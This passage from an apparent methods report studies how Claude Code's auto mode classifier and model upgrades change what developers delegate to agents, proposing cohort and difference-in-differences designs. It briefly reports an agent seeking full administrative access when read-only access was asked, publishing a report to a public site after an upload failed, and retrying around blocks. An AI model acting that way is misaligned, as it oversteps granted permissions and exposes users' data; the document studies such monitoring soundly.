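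*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger change in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers used a classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of users on personal plans who sent at least one request worth more than eight hours of work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of accounts that allow OpenAI to train on their data. The researchers mention that models improved and users gained experience over the period, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. Most of them work for OpenAI, and two of the academics took part as paid contractors.

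This kind of measure rises when people use the product more, because each additional request is another chance to exceed eight hours. But if every request had the same independent chance of doing so, users would have had to send about fourteen times as many requests to account for the whole increase. Heavier use probably explains some of the increase but not most of it.

Johnston and colleagues also argue that model capability alone does not explain adoption, because they would then expect similar use wherever the same model is available. Fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those on business plans and nearly everyone at OpenAI. This is good evidence that circumstances such as training, workplace expectations and access to files affect adoption. The comparison does not show why use rose over time within each group,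 and a better model may still have been the main reason.

In OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output rose from roughly 20% in early April 2026 to 75% within a month. The company was running training sessions and encouraging staff to adopt Codex at the time. GPT-5.5 and Auto-review also came out that month, although staff may have had them earlier. The rise is therefore hard to attribute to any one of these changes.

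### Measures that a safeguard changes directly

Some measures of autonomy change when a safeguard changes, even if users delegate the same tasks. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, which she attributes to sessions pausing less often.

Suppose the agent needs 45 minutes to complete the phone-number task, and Manual mode stops it for approval eight times at even intervals, so it works in nine stretches of five minutes each. In auto mode, if nothing is blocked, it works for 45 minutes without stopping. The uninterrupted stretch is nine times longer, but the developer has asked for the same migration on the same database.

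Some of the ninefold increase may still reflect new kinds of work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. He said that only auto mode made such work possible. An overnight job like this is a real change in delegation, although the engineer could still review the results before using them. The average combines jobs like his with ordinary tasks that have fewer pauses.

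The table shows what happens to several measures when a classifier replaces permission prompts and users' requests stay the same.

| Measure | Direct effect of replacing prompts with a classifier |
|---|---|
| Time between interruptions | Rises, because fewer prompts stop the agent |
| Share of sessions without manual approval | Rises, especially if the default changes |
| Pull requests per user | May rise, because work no longer waits for an answer |
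| Dangerous actions carried out | Fall if the classifier blocks more of them than users did |
| Dangerous actions attempted | May rise, because a blocked agent tries other routes |
| Share of requested tasks that involve production | No direct effect |

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This could happen even if their work is no riskier, because an agent that does not wait for approval can finish more of the same tasks. Those users may also have been more productive before they switched.

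Counts of dangerous actions can hide or exaggerate a change in how much users delegate. Suppose users ask for 100 production migrations a week and approve nearly all of them. A new classifier then blocks half. If users respond by requesting 200, about 100 still go through each week. A record of completed migrations would show no change, although users were trying to delegate twice as many. Counting attempts can exaggerate the change, because an agent that keeps looking for a way around a block can make several attempts for one request. It is usually better to count users' original requests.

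Users' approval habits can also change without a new release. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Manual approval was therefore becoming a weaker safeguard each month even before auto mode became the default, so a before-and-after comparison would lack a stable baseline.

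### Measuring what could go wrong

Measures of an action's consequences are more relevant to the question than measures of time. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls from the public API on a scale from 1 to 10. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Deploying fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. The riskiest group, which involved hidden ways to steal API keys, averaged 6.0. Anthropic expected many of the highest-risk groups to be security tests, but it could not tell tests from real use.

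The 0.8% figure is a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether consequential delegation is rising. A repeat measurement by Anthropic would depend partly on how many harmless steps surround each dangerous one. An agent that takes 124 harmless actions and then applies one migration has a rate of 0.8%. If a newer model reads and tests twice as much first, the rate falls to about 0.4%, although the user has delegated the same migration. Counting consequential tasks per user would avoid this problem.

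A useful measure has to account for both the size of a loss and the difficulty of undoing it, because the two don't always go together. A polite email can't be unsent, but that rarely matters. A corrupted database is serious even if the shop has a backup.

The action can also be more dangerous than the task the user delegated. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. Neither task was particularly risky. Records of what the agent tried to do would count both cases as risky, but the cases are evidence about the model's judgment, not about the users' willingness to delegate.

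Records of production access avoid some of these difficulties. A company could log whether a session began with credentials that allowed changes to a live system, and whether the user's request involved that system. The closest trend in these studies is the growth in the use of agents to operate software, but it does not separate read-only monitoring from changes that could take a service offline. Having access also doesn't mean the developer intended the agent to use it, since the credentials may be left over from an earlier task.

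### Keeping the grader fixed

Anthropic and OpenAI both used models to classify users' requests, because the companies have too many transcripts for people to read and want to protect users' privacy. If a company replaces the classifying model partway through a study, differences between the old and new models' judgments can look like a change in usage.

A change of grader matters most when the behavior being measured is rare. Suppose 1% of actions are irreversible. The old grader catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones, so it reports a rate of about 0.8%. A better grader catches 90% with the same false alarm rate, so it reports about 1.1%. Delegation of irreversible actions appears to have risen by more than a third, although users have done nothing differently. A company would be especially likely to misread the change if it upgraded the grader and the agent at the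 same time.

The simplest solution is to grade the whole period with the same model and instructions. If the company switches to a better grader, it can run the new one on the old transcripts too, so that the results are comparable. It can also have both graders assess some of the same sessions to estimate how much of a trend comes from the change of grader.

A fixed grader can still become less accurate as the agents change. Newer models may write longer transcripts or explain their actions more persuasively, which could change the errors an old grader makes. Researchers therefore need to check the grader independently at several points in time. In its June study, Anthropic compared its classifications with telemetry. Of the sessions its classifier labeled as creating or modifying code, more than 90% showed code changes in the telemetry. The company also acknowledged that sessions may be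 too long and complex for people to label reliably. Checking whether code changed is much easier than checking whether a mistake would have had serious consequences, so researchers cannot assume that measures of risk are as accurate.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has published one comparison of actual harm under manual approval and auto mode. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage to production, such as deleting rows from a live database. The agent took an action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was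 also higher with manual approval at every other severity level the company tested.

The result fits the experiment in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands that auto mode caught, and it has the advantage of coming from real work, where users had something to lose. But several features of the comparison could have created or enlarged the gap. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or describe any adjustment for differences between the two groups.

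The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they could differ between manual review and auto mode even if the risk per session were the same. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions under each kind of review, and 63 in each group involved serious unrequested harm, all of them flagged. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions if it reacts to dangerous actions that the classifier blocked, since these look alarming in a transcript but do no damage. We would need the number of sessions before flagging, and the rules for flagging them, to know whether this happened.

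Auto mode was optional in May and June, so the people who chose it may have been more careful than other users, or may have kept it for safer work. The Gusto engineer, for example, switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure. Vorwerck also describes the engineer at Nuro, who does all his coding in auto mode but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him.

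Choices like these could produce the whole gap. Suppose flagged sessions have a 1% chance of serious harm on ordinary work and a 10% chance on production systems, under either form of review. If production work makes up 59% of manual sessions and 16% of auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevents none. The true difference in tasks may be much smaller, but the published figures cannot rule out one this large.

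Because auto mode requires a newer model, the manual group may have included more sessions with models that make more mistakes. In that case, better models explain some of the gap, rather than the safeguard. Comparing only sessions on the same model version would remove the difference in models.

The comparison counts harm only when the user had not explicitly asked for it. A user who expects no further prompts may give broader permission at the start, which makes the same damage more likely to count as requested. The grader could also misjudge what the user authorized in the same way the classifier does, and the count would then miss some of auto mode's failures.

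At least one of these problems may understate auto mode's advantage. Auto mode sessions may run longer and include more actions, which gives each session more chances for something to go wrong. A comparison per action could therefore show a larger advantage than 6.3% against 2.4%. The published result is reasonable evidence that, among flagged sessions, those in auto mode were not more harmful, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much harm auto mode prevented.

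Total harm depends on how much users delegate as well as on the rate of harm per session, so even an accurate rate would not be enough to calculate it. If the flagged rates applied to comparable groups, 2,625 auto mode sessions would include as many cases of serious harm as 1,000 manual ones. A 25% increase in sessions, similar to the reported increase in pull requests, would therefore leave total harm far below its old level, but a threefold increase in equally risky sessions would raise it.

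Total harm also depends on who would otherwise have done the work. A developer who applies a migration by hand can corrupt the database too. If agents take over existing tasks, the harm they cause replaces some harm that people would have caused, but if users start tasks they would never have attempted without an agent, all of the resulting harm is additional. Agent telemetry records the delegated migration in both cases, but not the migrations that people used to do themselves.

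## Comparing users who stay on one model version

Company usage data combine the effects of new models, new safeguards and new users. A researcher can remove the effect of new models by studying a version-pinned cohort, a group of users who stay on one model version while others move to a newer one. If only some members of the cohort gain a safeguard, any later difference in delegation between them and the rest can't be due to a better model. However, choosing a model once from a menu isn't enough to keep the version fixed.

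### What pinning holds fixed

The developer at the online shop can select her model in Claude Code by an alias or by a full name. An alias such as "opus" points to whichever version Anthropic currently recommends, while a full name such as "claude-opus-4-8" identifies one version. Some full names also include the snapshot date, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists "opus" as Opus 5.5 on the company's own API, but an earlier version of the page listed it as Opus 4.8. If she chose the alias then, her model has changed without her changing a setting. On Microsoft's Foundry cloud service, the same alias means Opus 4.6, so two users with identical settings can have different models on the same day.

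Users who specify a model by its full name can still be moved to a newer version. The release that added Fable 5.1, part of the most capable model family in Claude Code, also changed "claude-fable-5" to the alias "fable" in the saved settings of individual users who connect directly to Anthropic, which moved them to the new model. It did not change project or administrator settings. Administrators who include "claude-opus-5" in a list of permitted models also permit Opus 5.5 unless they require exact matches or block the newer version by name.

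A user who stays on one model version can also get a better agent by raising the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tested more edge cases and checked more of its work at higher effort levels.

The harness keeps changing too. Anthropic has added to the list of actions that auto mode blocks in at least seven releases of Claude Code, so a user who updates the software but keeps the old model gets a stricter safeguard. The effect of harness changes on capability may be small. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Opus 5 on 45 coding tasks in several configurations of Claude Code, including a release a year older than the standard one. The model passed between 34 and 37 tasks in every configuration, and the old release mainly changed the cost. But with so few tasks, the test could easily miss a difference of a few percentage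 points, and a benchmark doesn't measure whether users' willingness to delegate changes.

Permission settings also need to be checked. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, users who had pinned a default kept it. For those who switched, auto mode added a classifier but also set aside broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command. The change may therefore be much larger for a user with such a rule than for one who had been reading every prompt.

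Anthropic can also change the safeguard from its own servers, either by setting which model the classifier runs on or by temporarily turning auto mode off. The classifier usually runs on Sonnet 5, but for sessions on Sonnet 4.6 it runs on Sonnet 4.6. If an administrator's list of permitted models leaves out Sonnet 5, the classifier normally runs on the session's own model. A company that permits only Opus 4.8 in order to hold the model fixed may therefore change the safeguard as well.

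### When another model does the work

Fable 5 has safety classifiers that screen requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. They are separate from auto mode's classifier, which checks the agent's actions. When a safety classifier flags a request in Claude Code, the harness can pass it to another model. For Fable 5.1, biology requests go to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The session then stays on the fallback model until the user switches back.

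This can happen on the first request of a session, because that request includes the project's standing instructions and the state of its code. If the shop's repository contains security code, Opus 4.8 could apply the developer's migration even though she selected Fable 5.1.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, cites Anthropic's figures for the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, where safety refusals caused a fifth of Fable 5's runs to be switched to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored only 1.6 points higher than Opus 4.8, and Hua attributes the small lead largely to this fallback. But replacing a fifth of the runs can't by itself explain much of it. If the switched runs did as well as Opus 4.8 does alone, Fable 5 led by an average of only 2 points on the other four-fifths. The fallback could have hidden a large lead only if Fable 5 was far better on the tasks its classifiers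 flagged, or if the switch harmed those runs.

How often a model falls back depends heavily on the type of work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of tasks in a broad index of economically useful work but refused about 35% in a test of long agent tasks.

The harness also affects whether a refused request goes to another model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) used the model through the API, where it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Across all the benchmarks, none of the 1,945 refused items went to another model. A user pinned to Fable 5 could therefore get another model's answer in one product and no answer in another.

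The classifiers can change while the model's name stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below its June score, after Anthropic re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. It still beat Opus 4.8's 45.3%. Anthropic later said Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, although they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

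In the delegation formula, this kind of safeguard lowers the success rate. Suppose the new model succeeds 95% of the time and the old one 90%. If a fifth of tasks fall back to the old model, the overall rate is 94%. With a 50% catch rate and a benefit of 1, the largest loss a well-informed user will accept falls from 38 to about 31. Someone who knows this and delegates less is responding to a weaker agent, even though she selected the same model and has no doubts about the protection.

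Auto mode can also affect capability. Besides reviewing actions, it encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, which could help with a well-defined task and hurt with a vague one. Users get both changes at once, so the safeguard effect in a pinned cohort includes any resulting change in success rates.

### What the records must contain

A cohort is fixed only if the records can show that nothing else changed, which requires more than the model's name.

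| Information in each record | What it lets a researcher check |
|---|---|
| Model requested, and model that answered each request | Whether an alias moved or another model took over |
| Effort level | Whether the same model was reasoning more or less |
| Harness version | Whether tools, instructions or block rules changed |
| Permission mode and the user's own rules | Which actions needed the user's approval |
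| Classifier's model, rules and verdicts | Whether the safeguard itself stayed the same |
| Plan, provider and administrator's restrictions | Why this user had the safeguard, or lacked it |
| The same user's sessions on other models | Whether risky work moved elsewhere |
| The original request | Whether the user delegated something consequential |

Companies that use Claude Code can collect some of this information themselves. Its structured output has a field for the models that actually ran. The permission mode alone doesn't show whether a user has encountered the auto mode classifier, because the classifier can also review shell commands in plan mode, where the agent explores and proposes changes before making any.

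For Cowork, a related agent for office work, Anthropic provides the permission mode, the classifier's verdict and the category behind it. The verdict "unavailable" means the check could not run, which distinguishes a failed check from a blocked action when the two could look alike to the user. In a 2025 version of its guide to monitoring Claude Code, Anthropic listed the harness version as an optional attribute of the usage metrics, off by default. If the attribute was off before a safeguard arrived, an analyst can't recover the missing versions from those metrics.

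Researchers outside the companies have less data. Claude Code normally adds the model's name to the code changes it helps write. Hua checked 200 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that the model named in the description matched the underlying commits in at least 96% of them. But only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests named the model in their descriptions. The label also doesn't include the permission mode, so researchers can use it to identify a pinned user but not a user who gained a safeguard.

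### The pinned comparison

Suppose some users pinned to the old model gain auto mode and others do not, perhaps because their plans received it on different dates. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the first group with the change in the second. If Y is the share of a group's delegated tasks that are consequential, then

safeguard effect = (Y_gained,after − Y_gained,before) − (Y_others,after − Y_others,before)

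The figures below are invented.

| Users pinned to the old model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained the safeguard | 11% | 14% | +3 points |
| Did not gain it | 8% | 9% | +1 point |

The estimate is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. The two groups don't need the same starting share, because the calculation uses only the changes. It assumes that without the safeguard, the first group would also have risen by one point, from 11% to 12%. Nobody can observe this, but an analyst can check whether the two groups' shares changed by similar amounts in the months before the safeguard.

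The second group makes it possible to remove the effect of changes that affect everyone. Hua notes, for example, that a fault lowered the quality of Claude Code for several days in April 2026 on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the recovery could look like the effect of a new safeguard. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the fault's effect if it was equal in both groups, but not if one group had stayed on an unaffected release of the harness.

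With records of individual tasks, a researcher can estimate the same quantity by regression:

Y_it = α_i + γ_t + δS_it + ε_it

Here Y_it is 1 if a task that user i delegates on day t is consequential and 0 otherwise. α_i is the user's usual level of risk, and γ_t is the effect of anything that changed for everyone that day. S_it is 1 once the user has the safeguard and 0 before then, δ is the safeguard's effect, and ε_it is the remaining variation. Hua fits a regression of this form to the share of pull requests that developers merge, with S_it representing access to Fable 5 instead of the safeguard.

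This comparison measures the safeguard's effect in the top row of the two-by-two table of models and safeguards, where the old model had a share of 10% without the safeguard and 12% with it. The cohort in the example started from 11%, so it recovers the 2-point difference but not the exact shares. To measure the safeguard's 5-point effect on the new model, in the bottom row, the researcher needs a second cohort pinned to that model, again with some users who gain the safeguard and some who don't.

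Detecting small effects requires many users. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the change in an individual's share of consequential tasks has a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for a 2-point effect then runs from about 0.2 to 3.8. With two cohorts of this size, the interval for the interaction (the 3-point difference between the rows) runs from roughly 0.5 to 5.5. A company with millions of users may have enough people on one old version, but a single customer studying its own staff probably won't.

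Not everyone who has access to a safeguard will use it. If only 40% of the first group turn auto mode on, an average effect of 2 points across the group means an average of 5 points among those who turn it on, provided that access alone changed nothing for the rest. Comparing adopters with everyone else would be simpler but less reliable, since people may turn auto mode on because they are about to attempt something ambitious.

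### When nobody has the old model with the safeguard

The top row may be impossible to fill, because auto mode does not run on models older than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two it supported at launch. Anthropic has since added later versions of both and the Fable models on its own API. But on the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, which also offer Claude models, auto mode requires Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 or later, or a Fable model.

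If the old model is Opus 4.5 and the new one is Opus 5, three of the four cells have data:

| Share of consequential tasks | Without auto mode | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10% | No users |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 20% |

An analyst can estimate that the new model adds 5 points without auto mode and that auto mode adds 5 points on the new model. The empty cell, for the old model with auto mode, could hold any value. If it were 12%, the two improvements would have a positive interaction of 3 points, and if it were 15%, their effects would add up with no interaction. The analyst also can't average the two orders of counting, because counting the safeguard first requires the missing value.

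The claim that most of the ten-point rise would have happened with the safeguard alone depends on the empty cell. That cell doesn't matter to a company deciding whether to keep auto mode on Opus 5, because nobody can buy Opus 4.5 with auto mode.

Choosing a later baseline solves the problem, at least on Anthropic's own API. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 both work there with permission prompts and with auto mode, so all four combinations of model and safeguard can occur. The safeguard still isn't completely constant, because Anthropic has revised the classifier since March. If the baseline were Sonnet 4.6, its sessions would use a different classifier from Opus 5 sessions even on the same day.

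Comparing providers may be useful because Opus 4.6 supports auto mode on Anthropic's API but not on Bedrock. A researcher could follow users pinned to Opus 4.6 on each service before and after the launch. Both groups would have the same model, but only the API users would gain access to the safeguard. But Bedrock customers may be larger companies with stricter rules, so the researcher would need to show that delegation had followed similar trends on the two services before March.

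### Who stays and who leaves

People who keep an old model may have unusual reasons. A bank might need to approve each version before its staff can use it, and a cautious team might wait for others to find the faults. When both groups being compared stay on one version, difference-in-differences removes the differences between them that don't change over time, but the result still describes only users who stay on one version. A safeguard that adds 2 points among cautious firms could add more among people who upgrade on the first day.

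Hua compared developers who changed models around five Claude releases in 2026 with developers who kept using another Claude model. Both groups opened a median of two pull requests in the week before the release and merged almost all of them. But switchers had opened 23.5% of theirs as outsiders to the project, compared with 11.7% for the others. This difference is relevant to who would be harmed by a mistake.

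Developers' work also changed when they switched models. The same developers opened 74.5% of their pull requests in their own repositories after switching, up from 64.3% before. Comparing each developer before and after the switch can therefore still reflect a change in tasks.

Many people use several models at once. Suppose a developer delegates 100 tasks a month to the old model, and ten are consequential. If she starts sending six of those ten to a newer model, the old model's records contain four consequential tasks out of 94, or about 4%. Her risk-taking appears to have fallen by more than half, although she delegates the same work. Researchers should therefore either include only users who have no sessions on other models or count all of a user's tasks regardless of model, though the second option no longer holds the model fixed.

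When users leave the group, the change in its makeup can look like an effect of safeguards. Imagine 1,000 users pinned to one model version, all of whom delegate equally often. Consequential work makes up 30% of the tasks delegated by 200 ambitious users and 5% of those delegated by the other 800, so the share for the whole group is 10%. If half the ambitious users then leave for a newer model, the share among those who remain is 7.8%, although no one has changed what they delegate.

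If equal numbers leave both groups, the drop cancels out, but the safeguard itself may influence who leaves. Users of Opus 4.6 on Bedrock have to upgrade to get auto mode, while those on Anthropic's API can get it without upgrading. Suppose half the ambitious users leave the Bedrock group for this reason and none leave the API group. The calculation then gives 0 − (−2.2), an apparent safeguard effect of 2.2 points, which is slightly larger than the real effect in the earlier example.

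Keeping only people who stay for the whole period holds each group's membership constant, but the people who stay may still differ between the two groups. In the Bedrock example, this would remove the spurious rise, because each remaining person behaves as before, but it would miss the response of the ambitious users who left. Researchers should report how many people left each group and how much consequential work those people had delegated before leaving.

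### Following everyone by their original version

Another solution is to group people by the version they used at the start and keep them in that group whatever they use later. Medical researchers do something similar in randomized trials when they analyze patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some stopped taking it. This keeps users who switch models in the analysis, provided the company can still follow their accounts.

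Comparing users who stay on one model version answers a different question. Suppose, using the shares from the two-by-two table, that the safeguard becomes available to one group on the old model, and 30% of them later move to the new model while the rest stay on the old model with the safeguard. In the other group, which never gets the safeguard, 10% move.

- With the safeguard, the average share is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 20% = 14.4%.
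- Without it, the average share is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 15% = 10.5%.

The difference is 3.9 points, almost twice the 2-point effect on users who keep the old model. This assumes that people who switch models would otherwise have behaved like people who stay. Some of the difference arises because the safeguard led more people to try the better model. The 3.9-point figure is the right measure of how releasing the safeguard changed total delegation among these users, but it overstates the safeguard effect, which holds the model fixed.

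### Forced retirement as a model change

Researchers can follow users who stay on one model version only until the developer retires it. Claude Code warns users who have selected a model with a scheduled retirement date, and after that date they have to switch to another model. The switch ends the study of the safeguard's effect on a fixed model, but researchers can use it to study the effect of changing the model.

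The researcher reverses the earlier design by comparing two groups that keep the same safeguard throughout. One group must leave the old model on a fixed date, while the other already uses its replacement. If both use auto mode, the difference between their changes estimates the rise from 12% to 20% in the two-by-two table, an 8-point capability effect. If both use permission prompts, it estimates the 5-point rise from 10% to 15%. The company chooses the date, so a user's sudden wish to attempt a migration can't explain why she changed models that day.

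This comparison works only if the old model supports the safeguard or the users keep it off. A Pro subscriber pinned to Opus 4.5 starts in Manual mode because her model doesn't support auto mode, her plan's default. When she moves to a newer model, her next session can start in auto mode. Her model and her safeguard would then change at the same time, which the design was meant to avoid. A user who has set Manual mode as her default doesn't have this problem.

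Ambitious users may leave an old version as soon as the company announces its retirement, so the people still using it on the last day are an unusual group. Researchers can instead follow everyone who was on the old version at the time of the announcement, though some of the change will then occur before the final date. The replacement model can also differ between users. For example, a session saved on a retired model reopens on whatever model the user's other settings select.

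A model change can also disturb habits for a while. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. It found that people settled into their own ways of wording requests within a handful of sessions, but returned to more exploratory behavior when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The two models had identical interfaces, so the interface can't explain the change.

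That evidence is historical and concerns chatbots, not agents that act on live systems. The users chose when to switch, and Zhu and colleagues say their data can't establish causes. They also studied how people phrased their opening requests, which may not indicate how much risk those people would take. Still, users whose old model is retired may try a few unfamiliar tasks out of curiosity and then return to their usual work. The Cursor study suggests that lasting changes in task complexity may take more than a month, so researchers should report the first weeks after a retirement separately from later months.

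## Using releases that reach users on different dates

A staggered release, in which a feature reaches different groups on different dates, lets a researcher study ordinary users rather than people who stay on an old model version. Those people are an unusual group, and researchers can't follow them once the developer retires that version. As in a forced retirement, the developer, not the user, chooses the dates. But staggering separates the safeguard's effect from the model's only if the safeguard's date varies among users whose access to the model changes in the same way.

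### What has to be staggered

Suppose a company gives half its customers a new model and a new safeguard on 1 June, and gives the other half both on 1 July. Difference-in-differences can remove any seasonal change and estimate how much the release increased the early half's delegation during June. But every customer has either both improvements or neither, so we can still estimate only the sum of the model effect m, the safeguard effect s and their interaction i, as when everyone got both on the same day. Splitting the release into ten waves instead of two would not change this.

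Suppose all customers get the model on 1 June, half get the safeguard on 1 July and the rest get it on 1 August. In July everyone has the new model, but only the first half have the safeguard. Subtracting the second half's change from June to July from the first half's gives s + i, the safeguard's effect on the new model, which was 5 points in the bottom row of the earlier two-by-two table. The 2-point effect on the old model remains unknown, because nobody used the old model with the safeguard. The model's effect also can't be separated from the effects of anything else that happened in June.

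### Auto mode's rollout by plan

The release of auto mode came close to this second pattern. Opus 5 was released on 24 July 2026, and auto mode became the default on some plans three weeks later and on the others in late September. Users could turn it on themselves before it became the default. Weekly digests from Anthropic (2026) give the dates when it reached the Pro plan and the cloud services, and the Claude Code changelog from Anthropic (2026) gives the dates of most of the later steps.

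| Date in 2026 | Users affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Team, with Enterprise and API to follow within days | Auto mode available as an option |
| 18–22 May | Pro | Available as an option |
| 1–5 June | Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry | Available as an option |
| 7 August | Pro, Max, Team | No more charge for the classifier's tokens |
| 14 August | Pro, Max, Team | Default for new sessions |
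| 19 September | Enterprise, API, cloud services | Classifier runs on the server by default, without a charge |
| 25 September | Cloud services, and sessions with telemetry off | Default for interactive sessions |
| 28 September | Every plan and provider | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions |
| Week of 26 October | Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team | Default for new sessions, as announced on 22 October |

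According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), users who had set their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and defaults managed by an organization did not change. Anthropic also says that even after September, sessions start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise at organizations that apply its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. These organizations could serve as a comparison group for the later period, but firms that handle medical records may be slower than others to delegate risky work.

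The October step extends the change beyond Claude Code. Anthropic said Enterprise administrators would get an email before auto mode became the default in the apps for their organizations, but gave no date.

Enterprise customers are the natural comparison group for August, though not all were still using prompts. Garner Health, for example, had already made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through its own settings. An analyst should exclude such organizations because the later change could not affect them.

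The comparison is cleanest for only about five weeks, from 14 August to 18 September. On 19 September, Enterprise and API users got the classifier at no charge, which made the option more attractive to them. Three days later, Opus 5.5 came out and the default model on Pro and Team Standard changed from Sonnet to Opus.

The default model differed between plans even within those five weeks. Sonnet 5 had become the default on Pro, Team Standard and Enterprise subscription seats at the end of June. Max subscribers and API accounts had Opus 4.8 as their default until July, when Opus 5 became Claude Code's default Opus model. Enterprise seats also switched to Opus at some point before 22 September. Max subscribers and API accounts are probably the closest match, because both had Opus as the default when Opus 5 arrived and only Max's permission default changed in August. They still differ in other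 ways, such as whether they pay by subscription or by use.

### What a change of default identifies

Both groups had access to auto mode before and after 14 August, so comparing them estimates the effect of making it the default. That effect is smaller than the effect of using auto mode, because many people's sessions did not change.

Suppose auto mode's share of sessions rises from 30% to 75% on the plans with the new default, and from 20% to 25% on Enterprise. The default has then moved 40% of sessions into auto mode (45 points minus 5). If the share of consequential sessions rises by 0.3 percentage points more on the plans with the new default than on Enterprise, the average effect across the sessions that the default moved is 0.3 / 0.40 = 0.75 points.

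This division assumes that the default affected delegation only by moving sessions into auto mode. That assumption could be wrong, because Anthropic told all readers of its announcement that the classifier had caught many more dangerous commands than paid testers had. Someone who had used auto mode since March might trust it more after reading the announcement. The end of the classifier charge a week earlier also made auto mode cheaper for people who already used it. Either change could raise delegation without moving anyone to a new mode, and the 0.75 would then be too high.

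The result applies to people who had left their permission mode unset. It is weak evidence about the enthusiasts who turned auto mode on in the spring. It also excludes most users who skip permission checks altogether, because they choose that mode with a startup flag or a saved setting, which a new default doesn't override. Auto mode adds the most protection for these users, and the result could miss almost all risk compensation among them.

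The date of the change also varied between users on the same plan. The new default required Claude Code version 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux and version 2.1.233 on Windows, and the first session after an upgrade could still start in Manual mode. Users who update early may differ from those who update late, so it is safer to use the plan's official date for everyone on it. Analysts should also group users by the plan they had before the announcement on 7 August, in case some changed plans because of it.

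### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They show the share of sessions that are consequential, and "consumer plans" means Pro, Max and Team combined.

| Share of consequential sessions | Before Opus 5 | After Opus 5 | After the default change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer plans | 2.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Enterprise | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

After the default change, the share rises by 0.7 points on consumer plans and by 0.4 points on Enterprise. The safeguard estimate is therefore 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 points. A before-and-after comparison on consumer plans alone would have given 0.7 points, more than twice as much.

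Subtracting the Enterprise change removes the delayed response to Opus 5 only if that response is equally large in both groups. Suppose users still learning what Opus 5 can do account for all of the 0.4-point rise on Enterprise and for 0.6 points of the rise on consumer plans. The delayed response is then 0.2 points larger on consumer plans, and the safeguard accounts for only 0.1 points.

The figure of 0.3 could also be too low, because individuals may adapt faster than large companies, which have to reorganize their work. If consumer users had largely adapted to Opus 5 by 14 August and Enterprise users had not, the Enterprise rise would include more of the delayed response.

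The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in percentage points or in proportion to the starting share. The Enterprise share grew by 24% in the last period, from 1.7% to 2.1%. If the consumer share had grown by the same proportion, it would have reached 2.84%, and the safeguard effect would be about 0.16 points. Comparing percentage points gives 0.3, nearly twice as much. The earlier periods fit the proportional comparison better. When Opus 5 arrived, the two shares grew by similar proportions (15% and 13%), but the consumer share grew 1.5 times as much in percentage points.

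Random variation adds further uncertainty. With 100,000 independent sessions in each of the four cells used for the estimate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points. In practice it would be wider, because sessions by the same person tend to be similar.

### A regression with two events

With weekly records for each user, a regression can include separate terms for the model and the safeguard:

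Y_it = α_i + γ_t + Σ_k μ_k M_it(k) + Σ_k σ_k S_it(k) + ε_it

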